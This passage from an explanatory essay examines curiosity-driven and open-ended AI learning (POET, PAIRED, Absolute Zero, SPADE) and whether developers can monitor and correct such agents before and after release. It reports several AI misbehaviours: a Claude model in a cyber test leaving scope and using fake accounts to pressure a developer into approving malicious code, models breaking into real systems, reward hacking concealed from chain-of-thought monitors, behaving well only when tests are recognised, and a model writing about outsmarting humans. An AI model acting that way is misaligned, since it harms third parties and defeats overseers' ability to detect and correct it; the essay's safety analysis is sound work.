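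Wang and colleagues gave up control deliberately. They wanted a space of environments "with possibilities beyond the imagination of its designer", and they write that such algorithms "will not tell us our destinations ahead of time". Some walkers learned to brace for landing after a long fall. But every walker was still learning to cross a two-dimensional landscape from left to right, and Wang and colleagues expect that even this world would eventually run out of new possibilities.

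### Mazes that are hard but possible

A program that generates environments needs some way to judge them. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) studied a case where the developer supplies a grid but leaves the positions of the walls, the goal and the agent unspecified. A program that chooses these positions at random will rarely produce a maze, and one that earns reward whenever the agent fails will wall off the goal.

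Their method, PAIRED, adds a second agent. The program that builds the maze earns the difference between the two agents' scores, which they call regret:

regret = score of the second agent − score of the agent in training

Suppose both agents score 1 in an open field and 0 when walls surround the goal. The regret is 0 in both cases, so the program gets no reward for either layout. If the second agent scores 0.8 in a winding corridor and the agent in training scores 0.3, the program's reward is 0.5. The reward therefore favors mazes that are difficult but possible, and harder ones as the agent improves.

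Dennis and colleagues tested the agents in two difficult mazes that a person had designed. Agents trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40 percent of attempts at the first maze and 18 percent at the second. Agents trained on random layouts never reached it in either. Agents trained with a program that earned reward for their failures reached it in 10 percent of attempts at the first and never in the second. PAIRED's designers did not define a maze for it, but they did supply walls, a goal and a reward for reaching the goal. Dennis and colleagues also suggest that designers could use such methods to find situations in which a system behaves badly before they release it.

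Later methods changed how the program picks environments. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one called ACCEL, which makes small edits to environments that have already produced high regret. Regret is hard to measure because the best possible score is usually unknown. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead scores an environment by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate, so the score is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) describes a program that builds each level while the agent is exploring it.

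More elaborate methods are not always better. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026) compared several methods on simulated four-legged robots. A terrain curriculum was among the best in 13 of 20 comparisons, more than any other method. ACCEL came second, and the original PAIRED was among the best in only one.

### A language model that sets its own exercises

Computer programs leave much more room for surprising subject matter than stumps and walls do, since a program can be about almost anything. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model invent programming exercises and learn by solving them. Each exercise involves a program, an input and the output that the program produces from it. The model must predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples.

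The model first proposes a program and an input. Software then runs the program and accepts it only if it finishes without an error, gives the same output twice, and avoids a list of software packages that could damage the system. The model then tries to solve the exercise several times, and the software checks its answers. It earns 1 for a correct answer. For proposing the exercise, it earns

r = 1 − p, or 0 if p is 0 or 1

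Here p is the share of attempts that succeeded. An exercise the model solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one it solves half the time earns 0.5. An exercise it always or never solves earns nothing. The formula is content-neutral because it depends only on p.

The researchers supplied just one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. The average score of a model with 7 billion parameters, already specialised in code, then rose from 56.6 to 61.6 percent on coding tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 percent on mathematics tests. Its overall score of 50.4 was 1.8 points higher than that of the best earlier model of its size, which had trained on 57,000 problems that people had selected.

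"Zero" refers only to this stage of training. The model could write programs because it had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code.

Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The full method raised a general-purpose model's overall score from 39.8 to 46.8. The score still reached 45.4 when the model earned no reward for proposing good exercises, and 43.3 when it practised only predicting outputs. So in these experiments the neutral reward for proposing exercises mattered less than the researchers' decision about which kinds of exercise to allow.

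Zhao and colleagues found something more worrying when they trained a different model, Llama-3.1-8B. In one piece of reasoning, it wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They call this an "uh-oh moment" and report several instances of worrying reasoning. Such a passage doesn't establish that the model had this goal or would have acted on it, but limiting its training to harmless programming exercises did not keep such ideas out of its reasoning. The software checked programs and answers, so the model could earn full reward for a correct answer whatever it wrote in its reasoning. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the method still needs human oversight.

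### What happens without a check

*LongZero* (2026) describes how researchers have since extended self-set tasks to games, computer agents and reasoning about long documents. These systems often fail if nothing outside the model determines which tasks are acceptable.

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, trained models to predict the output of their own programs. Accuracy before training was about 14 percent. It rose to between 67 and 71 percent with a filter that admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. Without the filter, it fell below 1 percent, whichever reward the researchers used.

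The collapse had two causes. Some models earned reward when their own answers agreed with one another, and they learned to repeat the same wrong answers. Others earned reward only for correct answers, but their training filled up with programs whose output changed from one run to the next, so they had no stable answer to learn.

Pu and colleagues then repeated the experiment in a simple language whose programs always give a single, definite number, so none could be ambiguous. Models rewarded for correct answers no longer collapsed without the filter, though they stayed close to their starting accuracy. A designer can therefore keep bad tasks out either by filtering them or by choosing an environment where they can't arise.

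In many subjects, answers can't be checked the way code can be checked by running it. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) reports that in these subjects models tend to set themselves tidy tasks like those in their original training data, and neglect things like subtle metaphors and rare paradoxes. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports that conversations between copies of a model drift into the same few patterns whatever the topic. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that standard measures of diversity failed to detect this narrowing.

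A model that learns only from its own output may learn nothing new, so researchers often bring in outside material. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes one system that writes questions based on documents and another that uses examples labelled in advance. Whoever chooses that material regains some influence over what the model learns. This qualifies the argument that curiosity will carry an agent far from anything its designer expected.

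*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines outside documents with an idea from PAIRED. A language model writes entire environments as code, including what happens after each action, what counts as success and how to check it. It also writes a hint for each environment. The same model then tries the environment with and without the hint, and its reward for designing the environment is its score with the hint minus its score without it. If it scores 0.9 with the hint and 0.3 without, the reward is 0.6. If the environment is impossible, the reward is zero because the hint doesn't help.

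The 30-billion-parameter model scored an average of 5.3 points higher on eight tests of mathematics, science, code and reasoning than the best model trained on a fixed set of environments. On one test of using software tools, the gain was 13.9 points. Liu and colleagues found that this success depended on both basing the environments on documents from a large collection of text and letting the model consult a record of earlier environments.

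The table compares what the designers of the four systems specified with what the systems generated.

| System | Specified by the designers | Generated by the system |
|---|---|---|
| POET | A walker, a few kinds of obstacle, a reward for moving forward | Obstacle courses and ways to cross them |
| PAIRED | A grid, walls, a goal, a reward for reaching it | The layout of each maze and ways through it |
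| Absolute Zero | A programming language, three kinds of exercise, checks on programs and answers | Programs, inputs and solutions |
| SPADE | A collection of documents, a format for environments, a check that the code runs, a reward based on hints | The rules, goals and scoring of each environment, and ways to succeed in it |

The designers decided what success meant in POET and PAIRED, whereas in SPADE the model writes the test of success for each environment and the designers influence that test only indirectly. They can choose the documents the model works from, but a document about a bank could lead to an environment about detecting fraud or one about committing it.

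### Do data choices shape values?

These experiments measured skills. Quintin Pope, who doubts that human evolution can tell us much about AI, thinks a designer's choice of data also shapes values, because today's models get their values and goals mostly from their training data. He expects that changing the procedure for adjusting a model's weights would have very little effect on how nice the model was. Architecture, the arrangement of a model's parts, seems to him value-neutral, unlike data.

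Pope reads human history in the same way. Each person alive today learned from scratch in the modern world, rather than training in prehistoric Africa and then moving to a city. On this account, modern people have much the same kind of brain as their ancestors, and want different things largely because they had different training data. A designer who controls an AI's data would then have a strong influence on what it comes to want.

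But no designer chose modern people's training data. Earlier generations made the books, cities and video games that later ones learned from. Pope concedes that something similar could happen with AIs that repeatedly refine their own training data. AI progress might suddenly speed up this way or through AIs helping with AI research, and he finds the first riskier because strange feedback loops could lead an AI away from values compatible with ours.

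He still thinks the risk is manageable. Training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it do similar things in similar situations, so a designer can predict the effect of each step fairly well. He also expects an AI to struggle to become competent in a new field without collecting new data from it. He is less confident about effects that build up over many steps, as when later models learn from the output of earlier ones.

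A curiosity drive makes Pope's distinction harder to apply. The drive is part of the learning method, which Pope would expect to have little effect on values, but it also selects the agent's data. If data shapes values, a designer who lets a neutral drive choose the data keeps only the influence that comes from deciding what is available to the agent.

### When the choice of world stops binding

An agent in a library can learn only what the library contains. But if it has time for only 100 of 10,000 books, the designer who chose the library has left most of the decision to the agent. The designer also may not know what is in all the books. The agent that learned to hallucinate its way to the Oracle in NetHack used a monster and a rule that were already in the game. Dennis and colleagues note that competition between agents can also produce complex skills that the developer did not anticipate.

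Leaving a subject out of an agent's environment doesn't always prevent the agent from getting better at it. Absolute Zero's exercises were all about programs, yet the model improved more on mathematics tests than on coding tests. Removing the lock from a room more reliably keeps an agent from learning to open locks if the agent has never encountered one and can't learn the same skill from something else. A language model has usually read about locks before its designer chooses any exercises.

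Agents can also add to their options by changing their environment. POET's walkers couldn't move a stump or dig a hole, so each course stayed as the program had made it. The curious agents whose long rallies broke the game of Pong had slightly more power to change their environment, and an agent that can write and run programs has far more. If its designer put it in an empty room with a computer, it could create Rule 110 or an endless supply of other puzzles for itself.

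The designer's choice of world therefore limits what the agent learns only until the agent can reach or make something to learn that the designer did not put there. Until then, the choice can exclude subjects more reliably than a language model's judgement about which tasks are boring, since an agent can't practise a task that doesn't exist. Releasing the agent may end this limit sooner, because the agent may then keep learning in surroundings that the designer did not choose.

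Designers who want an agent to keep learning have a reason to let this happen, because a world whose contents they can list in full, like the original POET's, eventually runs out of new challenges.

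## Can designers see what is being learned and correct it in time?

A designer who can't control everything an agent will meet can still watch what it learns. If a robot starts picking locks halfway through training, its developers can notice, stop the training and change something. Natural selection could only affect which genes the next generation inherited, so it could not act on what an individual was learning.

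Quintin Pope thinks this difference makes evolution a poor guide to AI. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, lists what developers would have to do to repeat evolution's failure for the same reasons:

1. Deliberately create an inner learner whose objective doesn't mention human values. In the human case, the inner learner is the brain, and its objective doesn't mention genetic fitness.
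2. Give the inner learner billions of times more optimisation (trial, error and adjustment) than the outer process that designed it.
3. Let the inner learner run without supervision, limits or intervention.

Pope compares this to building a car with landmines for hubcaps. He thinks developers would avoid it even if they cared only about performance, because it wastes computing power. One well-known method for training systems to learn quickly used 10 to 40 times as much computation for the inner learner as for the outer process. Other researchers later got about the same performance with almost none of the inner computation.

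A content-neutral drive meets the first condition because its formula doesn't refer to anyone's values. A search for better drives helps only slightly to meet the second. In the two-box experiment, for example, an agent learned for at least 10,000 steps before the researchers scored its reward. For an agent driven by curiosity alone, Pope's reassurance therefore depends mostly on supervision.

### How often can anyone step in?

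Pope measures the gap between evolution and the brain by counting updates, the small changes a learner makes to itself. He assumes, conservatively, that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion

Pope gives a figure of about 1.2 billion learning updates per generation. Over the same period, evolution makes one small adjustment to the species' genes. What individuals learn is lost when they die, except for what they pass on through culture. Even if only a ten-thousandth of a generation's learning survives, that amounts to about 120,000 updates. Pope concludes that culture advances around 100,000 times faster than biological evolution, and he uses this to explain humanity's sudden rise.

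A developer can step in far more often. Suppose a language model trains on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and updates its weights after every 10 million, for a total of a million updates. If the developer saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, every 1,000 updates, there will be 1,000 points at which the developer could pause, test the model and change the training. Thorough tests take time, so suppose the developer fully tests only 20 evenly spaced checkpoints.

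| Learner | Updates between chances to step in |
|---|---|
| Human brain, with evolution acting once a generation | 1,200,000,000 |
| Language model, 20 checkpoints tested | 50,000 |
| Language model, all 1,000 checkpoints tested | 1,000 |

On these assumptions, even the developers who test 20 checkpoints get 24,000 times as many chances per update as evolution does. They can also return to an earlier checkpoint and examine what the model has learned. These numbers are invented, but Groth and colleagues did save 1,000 copies of their curious robot arm during training. It consistently lifted the red cube for a period covering about 150 of those copies, so regular testing would have revealed the skill, but testing only the final robot could have missed it.

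The ratio of 24,000 measures opportunities rather than control, since one update to a brain is very different from one update based on 10 million tokens. How much an agent can discover between tests matters more. In the earlier example of the locked room, a designer who tested the agent after every round of practice would see its errors on the lock falling and could remove the lock before the agent got out. A designer who tested it every ten rounds would find it already in the next room with the radio.

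The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected to Pope's conditions along similar lines. He saw no reason why the inner learner would need billions of times more optimisation, rather than just enough to outdo the outer process at whatever matters. He also thought things could go wrong even with supervision, if it was too weak.

Mowshowitz argued that reproduction provides some check on human culture. For example, a religious movement whose members all become monks and nuns will have trouble growing. This check has weakened as culture has come to change faster relative to the length of a human life.

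Pope replied that his list was meant to cover only failures with the same causes as evolution's, not every way an AI could go wrong. That is a fair defence, but it limits what we can conclude from the list. Developers can avoid all of evolution's mistakes and still check too slowly, as the designer with the ten-round schedule did.

### Testing before release and supervising afterwards

Steven Byrnes agrees that developers have tools that Ev, the absent designer in his story, didn't use. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, he distinguishes testing an AI before release from supervising it while it works and learns.

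Byrnes supports testing but doesn't think it can provide high confidence. He has seen a great deal of human behaviour and can examine his own mind, yet he is "radically uncertain" about what humanity will be like in future. An AI that ran a company would have to keep working out new things in new fields, and he compares the resulting changes in its goals to the way a person's values shift over decades. Nobody could observe that shift by watching the person answer one question.

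Some simple probability shows which part of this problem more testing can solve. If an agent misbehaves in a fraction p of test runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs once in 1,000 runs, testers have a 96 percent chance of missing it in 43 runs. They would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. But if the behaviour depends on something the agent hasn't discovered yet, no number of runs will reveal it. For example, watching the agent in its locked room would not show testers what it would do with a radio it hasn't found.

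Byrnes considers supervision during learning "a bigger deal". Ev was away for 100,000 years, and people can watch an AI more closely than that. If they were involved at every step, they could look at each discovery as it came and say what to do about it.

However, he doubts that people could keep up. He thinks many optimists picture AI as people have used it so far, as a tool whose results a person judges before deciding what to build on. An AI that could make those judgements itself could build one idea on another without waiting for anyone. Its developers could still require it to wait, but that would slow it down.

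One reader replied that each new model is likely to be only somewhat more capable than the last, which would let developers learn from each version and fix the problems they found. Byrnes answered that this describes improvements made by people, such as more data or a larger network. Humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons over 100,000 years with much the same brains. An agent that learned in this way could change enormously between one version and the next. Designers of open-ended learning are trying to build such agents, so the reader's argument is weakest for the agents that a curiosity drive is meant to produce.

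### What monitoring catches now

The best recent evidence on monitoring comes from language models. The models described here did not learn mainly through curiosity, but first from human text, then from tasks and from examples or judgements of good behaviour. We can therefore use this evidence to assess how well people can monitor a capable AI, but not to predict what an AI driven by curiosity would learn.

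**Behavioural tests** can reveal serious problems. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and the anti-hacking safeguards Anthropic uses on its general releases were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

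Newer models behaved better, but it isn't clear why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or the models' awareness that they were being tested. If it was awareness, the developers may have corrected only how the models behave in what they recognize as tests.

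Monitoring can also be late. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other tests in which Claude models broke into real systems. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts, and staff found the fourth incident, from January 2026, only in August, while gathering material to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

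Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those and found no other incidents as serious. People could not have read that many transcripts. In the imaginary training run, the model processes 10 billion tokens between one checkpoint and the next. If those tokens were an agent's own notes on its explorations, a person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need about 57 years to read them. Supervision on this scale depends on other AIs, and on someone knowing what those AIs should look for.

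**Reading a model's reasoning** can reveal things that its actions don't. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. The OpenAI paper *CoT Monitoring*, from March 2025, studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. A second model that read the chain of thought could catch this far better than one that saw only actions and outputs, and the weaker GPT-4o could monitor the stronger o3-mini.

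Designers could then penalise a model whenever the monitor catches it cheating. The OpenAI researchers found that a little of this could make models both more capable and better behaved. With too much, the models kept cheating but learned to leave their intentions out of the chain of thought.

Google found a similar effect in a small training run that was not part of any released model. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain that a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less common in the reasoning over the course of training, while signs of it in the solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2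 percent to 36.4 percent.

A monitor that relied only on the written reasoning would therefore have missed at least 112 of every 1,000 shortcuts at the start and at least 364 at the end. Someone who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

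Anthropic has had the same problem as Google. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), highlights Anthropic's disclosure that its own training had exposed models' reasoning to grading.

**Interpretability** means examining the network itself, so it doesn't depend on what the model writes. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal: doing whatever it predicted an automated grader would rate highly. They asked four teams, who didn't know the goal, to investigate. Three teams found it, using interpretability along with searches of the training data and tests of the model's behaviour. The fourth, which could only converse with the model as an ordinary user would, did not. This is encouraging for developers, who have the access that the fourth team lacked. But the teams knew there was something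 to find, and the researchers had planted a goal that was easy to describe.

Finding the components that produce a behaviour also may not be enough to remove it. Pope describes a study in which researchers found components that copy a person's name to the right place in a sentence. When they disabled these, other components that had been doing something else started copying the name. Pope is more sceptical of interpretability than of other safety methods, partly because it depends on the details of a network's design and may need reworking when the design changes.

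These methods would not all work equally well on a curious agent. The robot arm that learned to balance cubes on their corners produced no written reasoning. An agent that learned from its own exploration rather than from human text might also form concepts that people have no words for, which would make its network harder to interpret.

### Does a correction carry over?

A designer who sees a problem can train against it, but the agent will keep finding new situations that the training didn't cover. The correction is of limited use if it works only in familiar situations.

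Kutasov and colleagues found in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) that some corrections do carry over. They trained an older Claude model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Its misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test that put the model itself into fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from resisting temptation. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

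Training the models directly on cases like those in the test improved their test scores but not their behaviour in separate audits. So the most obvious correction, finding the bad behaviour and training against it, carried over least. A developer who judged it by the original test alone would have thought it had worked.

The timing of a correction may also matter. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* identifies supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples of good responses, as an especially effective stage for changing the behavior of Google's Gemini models.

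Pope expects training to carry over to similar situations, but it is hard to know which situations will count as similar for the model. People see much more similarity between a test case and an audit of the same fault than between giving advice and facing a dilemma.

Outside reviewers have been cautious about how much these methods achieve together. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. It listed several ways this could be wrong, including that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger.

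Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect it if the risk were higher. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of the report, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

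The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote, though it did neither. Their conclusion still suggests that curious agents will be hard to supervise. If an AI is safe mainly because it can't do certain things, a drive that rewards it for learning new abilities will gradually remove the reason for thinking it safe.

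### Seeing and correcting knowledge, skills and goals

Knowledge is the easiest of the three to check. A designer can question an agent or compare its predictions with what happens, and can correct a false belief by showing the agent evidence. But the designer has to think of the questions, and an agent that can hide what it knows may deliberately answer badly.

Skills are harder to see because an agent may never have had occasion to use them, and testers need a suitable test to find them. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, a skill that could help a model evade monitoring. Nobody knew this when the model came out because the test for it didn't exist yet.

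Even with good tests, people may disagree about what the results mean. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered how far the models Anthropic had in mid-July could automate AI research. METR, which had extensive access to private data, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold meant to give early warning. It published the review in November, nearly four months after the date it assessed.

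Removing a skill or a piece of knowledge is harder than adding one, and a curiosity drive can lead the agent to relearn what the designer removes. By the time the agent in the locked room can open its door, another round of practice on the lock would earn it a reward of only 2.5. If the designer then erases what it has learned, so that its errors return to 40, the next round will earn it 20, as the first round did. Unless the designer also removes the lock or changes the drive, the agent has good reason to relearn the skill.

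Of the things an agent learns, its goals are the hardest to see. Designers can't tell from the parcel-fetching robot's behaviour whether its goal is to get the parcels or only to visit the room until someone moves the parcels to another room. The auditing experiment suggests that investigators with full access can sometimes find a goal that behaviour alone doesn't reveal. The work on ethical dilemmas suggests that developers can also change goals by further training, but they can confirm the change only with the same imperfect methods they used to find the problem. If the agent has learned to behave well only when it expects a test, its behaviour in tests won't show whether its goal has been corrected or concealed.

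Restoring an old checkpoint avoids some of these problems because it undoes changes to knowledge, skills and goals together, including any that nobody has noticed. The designer needs to know roughly when the trouble started, and loses everything useful the agent has learned since. The agent may also learn the same thing again if its drive and surroundings haven't changed. And a checkpoint restores only the agent. If the agent had already opened the door, the door would still be open, and the radio would be new to the agent again.

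## What control does a designer keep once an agent learns after release?

A designer can restore an old checkpoint only while they still have access to the agent. Suppose a company trains a curious robot, tests it, and sells 1,000 copies to households. Each copy keeps learning as people use it, with lasting changes to its weights, memory or stock of skills.

One argument is that the company loses control of the robots once it sells them. It no longer chooses their environment, so it can't keep them away from locks. The robots also learn different things. If one learns to open cupboards and another learns to fetch the post, the company can't find out about the cupboards by testing the second robot. And each discovery leads to others that the company didn't plan for, as when a robot opens a cupboard and finds the car keys.

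Safety tests can also go out of date when an agent keeps learning after release. Oxford AIGI's essay *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, test it and release it, so users get the same model that the testers saw. Its hypothetical example is a coding assistant that refuses to write malware in tests but keeps learning from users' satisfaction after release. Some users push back on its refusals, most of them for legitimate reasons, and the assistant gradually refuses less, though nobody attacked it or intended the change.

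Steven Byrnes expects capable AIs generally to keep learning after release. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* he compares them to adult humans, who "really never stop learning new things". On that view, designers would never have a final version to test.

But the argument leaves out that a designer can lose control of the environment and still have access to the agent. A company that runs an agent on its own computers can still read the agent's notes, pause it and replace it, though it can't do any of this to other people's copies if it has published the weights.

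### Weights, memories and skills

How much a designer can inspect or undo also depends on where the agent stores what it learns.

| What changes | Inspecting it | Undoing it | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Mostly by testing behaviour | Restore a checkpoint, losing everything learned since | Freeze them, which stops new learning but keeps the old |
| Memory, such as notes and summaries | Read it, though its effect on behaviour is harder to judge | Delete entries and anything the agent derived from them | Run the agent without its memory |
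| Skills and tools, such as saved programs | Read the code, or test the skill if it is a neural network | Delete the skill or restore an earlier version | Block the skill or the tools it uses |

An agent's weights are the hardest part to repair. As Oxford AIGI points out, a developer can delete a harmful document from an agent's files, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from its weights. Later learning can also overwrite the model's safety training, which is stored in the same weights.

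Deleting a memory may not undo its effects. Suppose a robot notes that its owner let it open one cupboard, and later summarises its notes as "cupboards are fine to open". Deleting the first note would leave the rule in place. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that agents often drop dates and sources when they summarise, and that bad behaviour can long outlast the entry that caused it. Few of the studies it covers deal with rollback or secure deletion.

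In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested what happens when someone undoes only the most visible change to an agent. The agent was a language model with a written description of its character, including instructions to be careful and admit uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with a description that called for quick, decisive answers, and let the agent store memories of users who preferred speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories.

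A second model scored the agent's answers to five risky workplace questions for decisiveness. The average was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 with the new description and memories, and 5.4 after Tallam restored the old description. The share of the change that survived was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

The experiment was small and used one family of models. The weights never changed, so deleting the memories too would have returned the agent to its starting state. Developers would be wrong to assume that restoring the part people can easily read also resets the rest. *Context Scaling* (2026) recommends that developers keep numbered versions of both memories and weights, and be able to roll back and audit each separately.

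Tallam also proposes a rough score for how hard each kind of change is to govern:

g = μc(1 − r) / (o + 0.05)

Here μ is how often the change happens, c is how strongly it affects the rest of the agent, r is how easily people can reverse it, and o is how easily they can observe it, each on a scale from 0 to 1. With Tallam's values, which are illustrative guesses, the self-description scores 0.02, memory 0.61 and weights 0.90. The self-description changes most often, but anyone can read it and change it back.

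A saved skill can do more direct damage than a saved note because the agent can run it. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveys systems that turn a successful series of actions into a reusable procedure, and finds that they tend to neglect testing the procedure, limiting where the agent may use it, and retiring it. But retirement can work, and *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites tests in which agents did not retrieve risky skills again after a control system retired them.

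Robots' skills are often harder to check. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) points out that retraining a skill produces no list of what changed, and that a fault may appear only once the robot is in use.

### Why good behaviour so far is weak evidence

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, express the problem of outdated tests as a formula. They consider a system that keeps producing outputs, such as plans or discoveries, and an observer who tries to predict them. At time t, the observer's estimate of the risk from a future output A is

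Rₜ(A) = E[h(A) | Mₜ]

The symbol h(A) stands for the harm the output does, E for the expected value, and Mₜ for what the observer has learned by time t. An output is acceptably safe if its estimated risk is no higher than a threshold ε. A safety certificate fails if there is an output A₁ and a later one A₂ such that

Rₜ(A₁) ≤ ε and Rₜ(A₂) > ε

Suppose the robot company accepts up to $5 of expected damage per robot per day. It thinks each robot has a 1 percent chance of breaking a $100 vase tomorrow, so the expected damage is $1. For the same day next year, it thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the robot will have learned to open the front door, in which case the expected damage is $200. If the expected damage is otherwise still $1, the total for that day is 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $200 = $20.90, more than four times the limit. The robot is within the limit tomorrow, but the company can infer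 almost nothing from its good behaviour then about how it will behave next year.

Both estimates use only what the company knows today, so the formula describes a danger that the company can already foresee. A company that had never thought about the front door would estimate $1 for both days, so the condition would not hold, even though the robot would be just as dangerous.

Sheth and colleagues call a system open-ended if its outputs are both novel and learnable. Novel means that an observer who stops watching will always face later outputs that are harder to predict. Novelty alone doesn't make the outputs harmful, since a system could compose new tunes forever. Learnable means that an observer who has seen more of the outputs predicts later ones better, which helps a designer who keeps watching. The definition is therefore a good argument against certifying an agent only once, but it doesn't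 show that continued supervision must fail.

### How much released systems learn in late 2026

The leading language models mostly don't change their weights in use. *Teaching AI to learn*, published by Transformer, explains that when Anthropic's model Claude seems to remember a user, it is consulting a separate database. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also finds no frontier model that updates its weights during use. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that written memories will become a useful substitute for such updates over 2026 and 2027.

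Continual learning was still an open problem in the autumn of 2026. Beren Millidge described it that way in a September interview with Patel (2026, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*). *我們距離RSI还有多远？* (张), a Chinese report on the conversation, gives an explanation from Charlie O'Neill, another interviewee. After hundreds of small updates, models that learn by imitation begin to lose general abilities they learned earlier. Reinforcement learning changes the weights less and so preserves more, but it adds little new knowledge. In late November, Patel (2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*) still maintained that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

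The clearest exception is Composer, a coding model from the company Cursor. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a training cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into rewards and updates the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if it hasn't become significantly worse. In one comparison, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 percent and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent. Cursor also trains a model called Tab, based on whether programmers accept or reject its suggestions. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and each new version takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

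Even Composer is trained, frozen, tested and released in the usual order. Cursor has made the cycle much shorter, but each user still talks to a version whose weights stay fixed.

Composer's reward comes from users, so it is extrinsic. No released system seems to keep learning from an intrinsic drive, and Sheth and colleagues write that fully open-ended systems are "not yet widely deployed". Some language models received novelty bonuses while learning to reason, but they no longer receive them after training.

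The evidence on robots comes mainly from research. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* cites an approach in which robots retrain on the job and a person decides how much autonomy each new version gets.

Some researchers want agents to learn far more after release. Richard Sutton, who with David Silver proposed letting users' feedback adjust an agent's reward, has founded the company Oak Lab with Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises their argument that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's picture of it will always need updating.

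### What a designer can still change

After release, a designer's control over an agent depends on having access to it, a record of what it has learned, and someone who notices when it goes wrong. All three were easy to get in the laboratory.

**Retuning the drive** requires access to the program that calculates the reward. If household robots keep opening cupboards, the company could reduce the reward for novelty, though the robots would still know how to open them. Changing the reward wouldn't affect an agent that learns only by writing notes, because its weights no longer change with reward. Someone also has to notice the problem. Cursor changed Composer's reward after monitoring showed that the model was asking questions to avoid risky edits.

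**Changing the mixture** means giving extrinsic reward more weight, which requires a way to measure success in places the designer doesn't control. Cursor can measure success because its software records what happens to each edit. A robot's maker might have to ask owners whether the kitchen is tidy, and many wouldn't answer.

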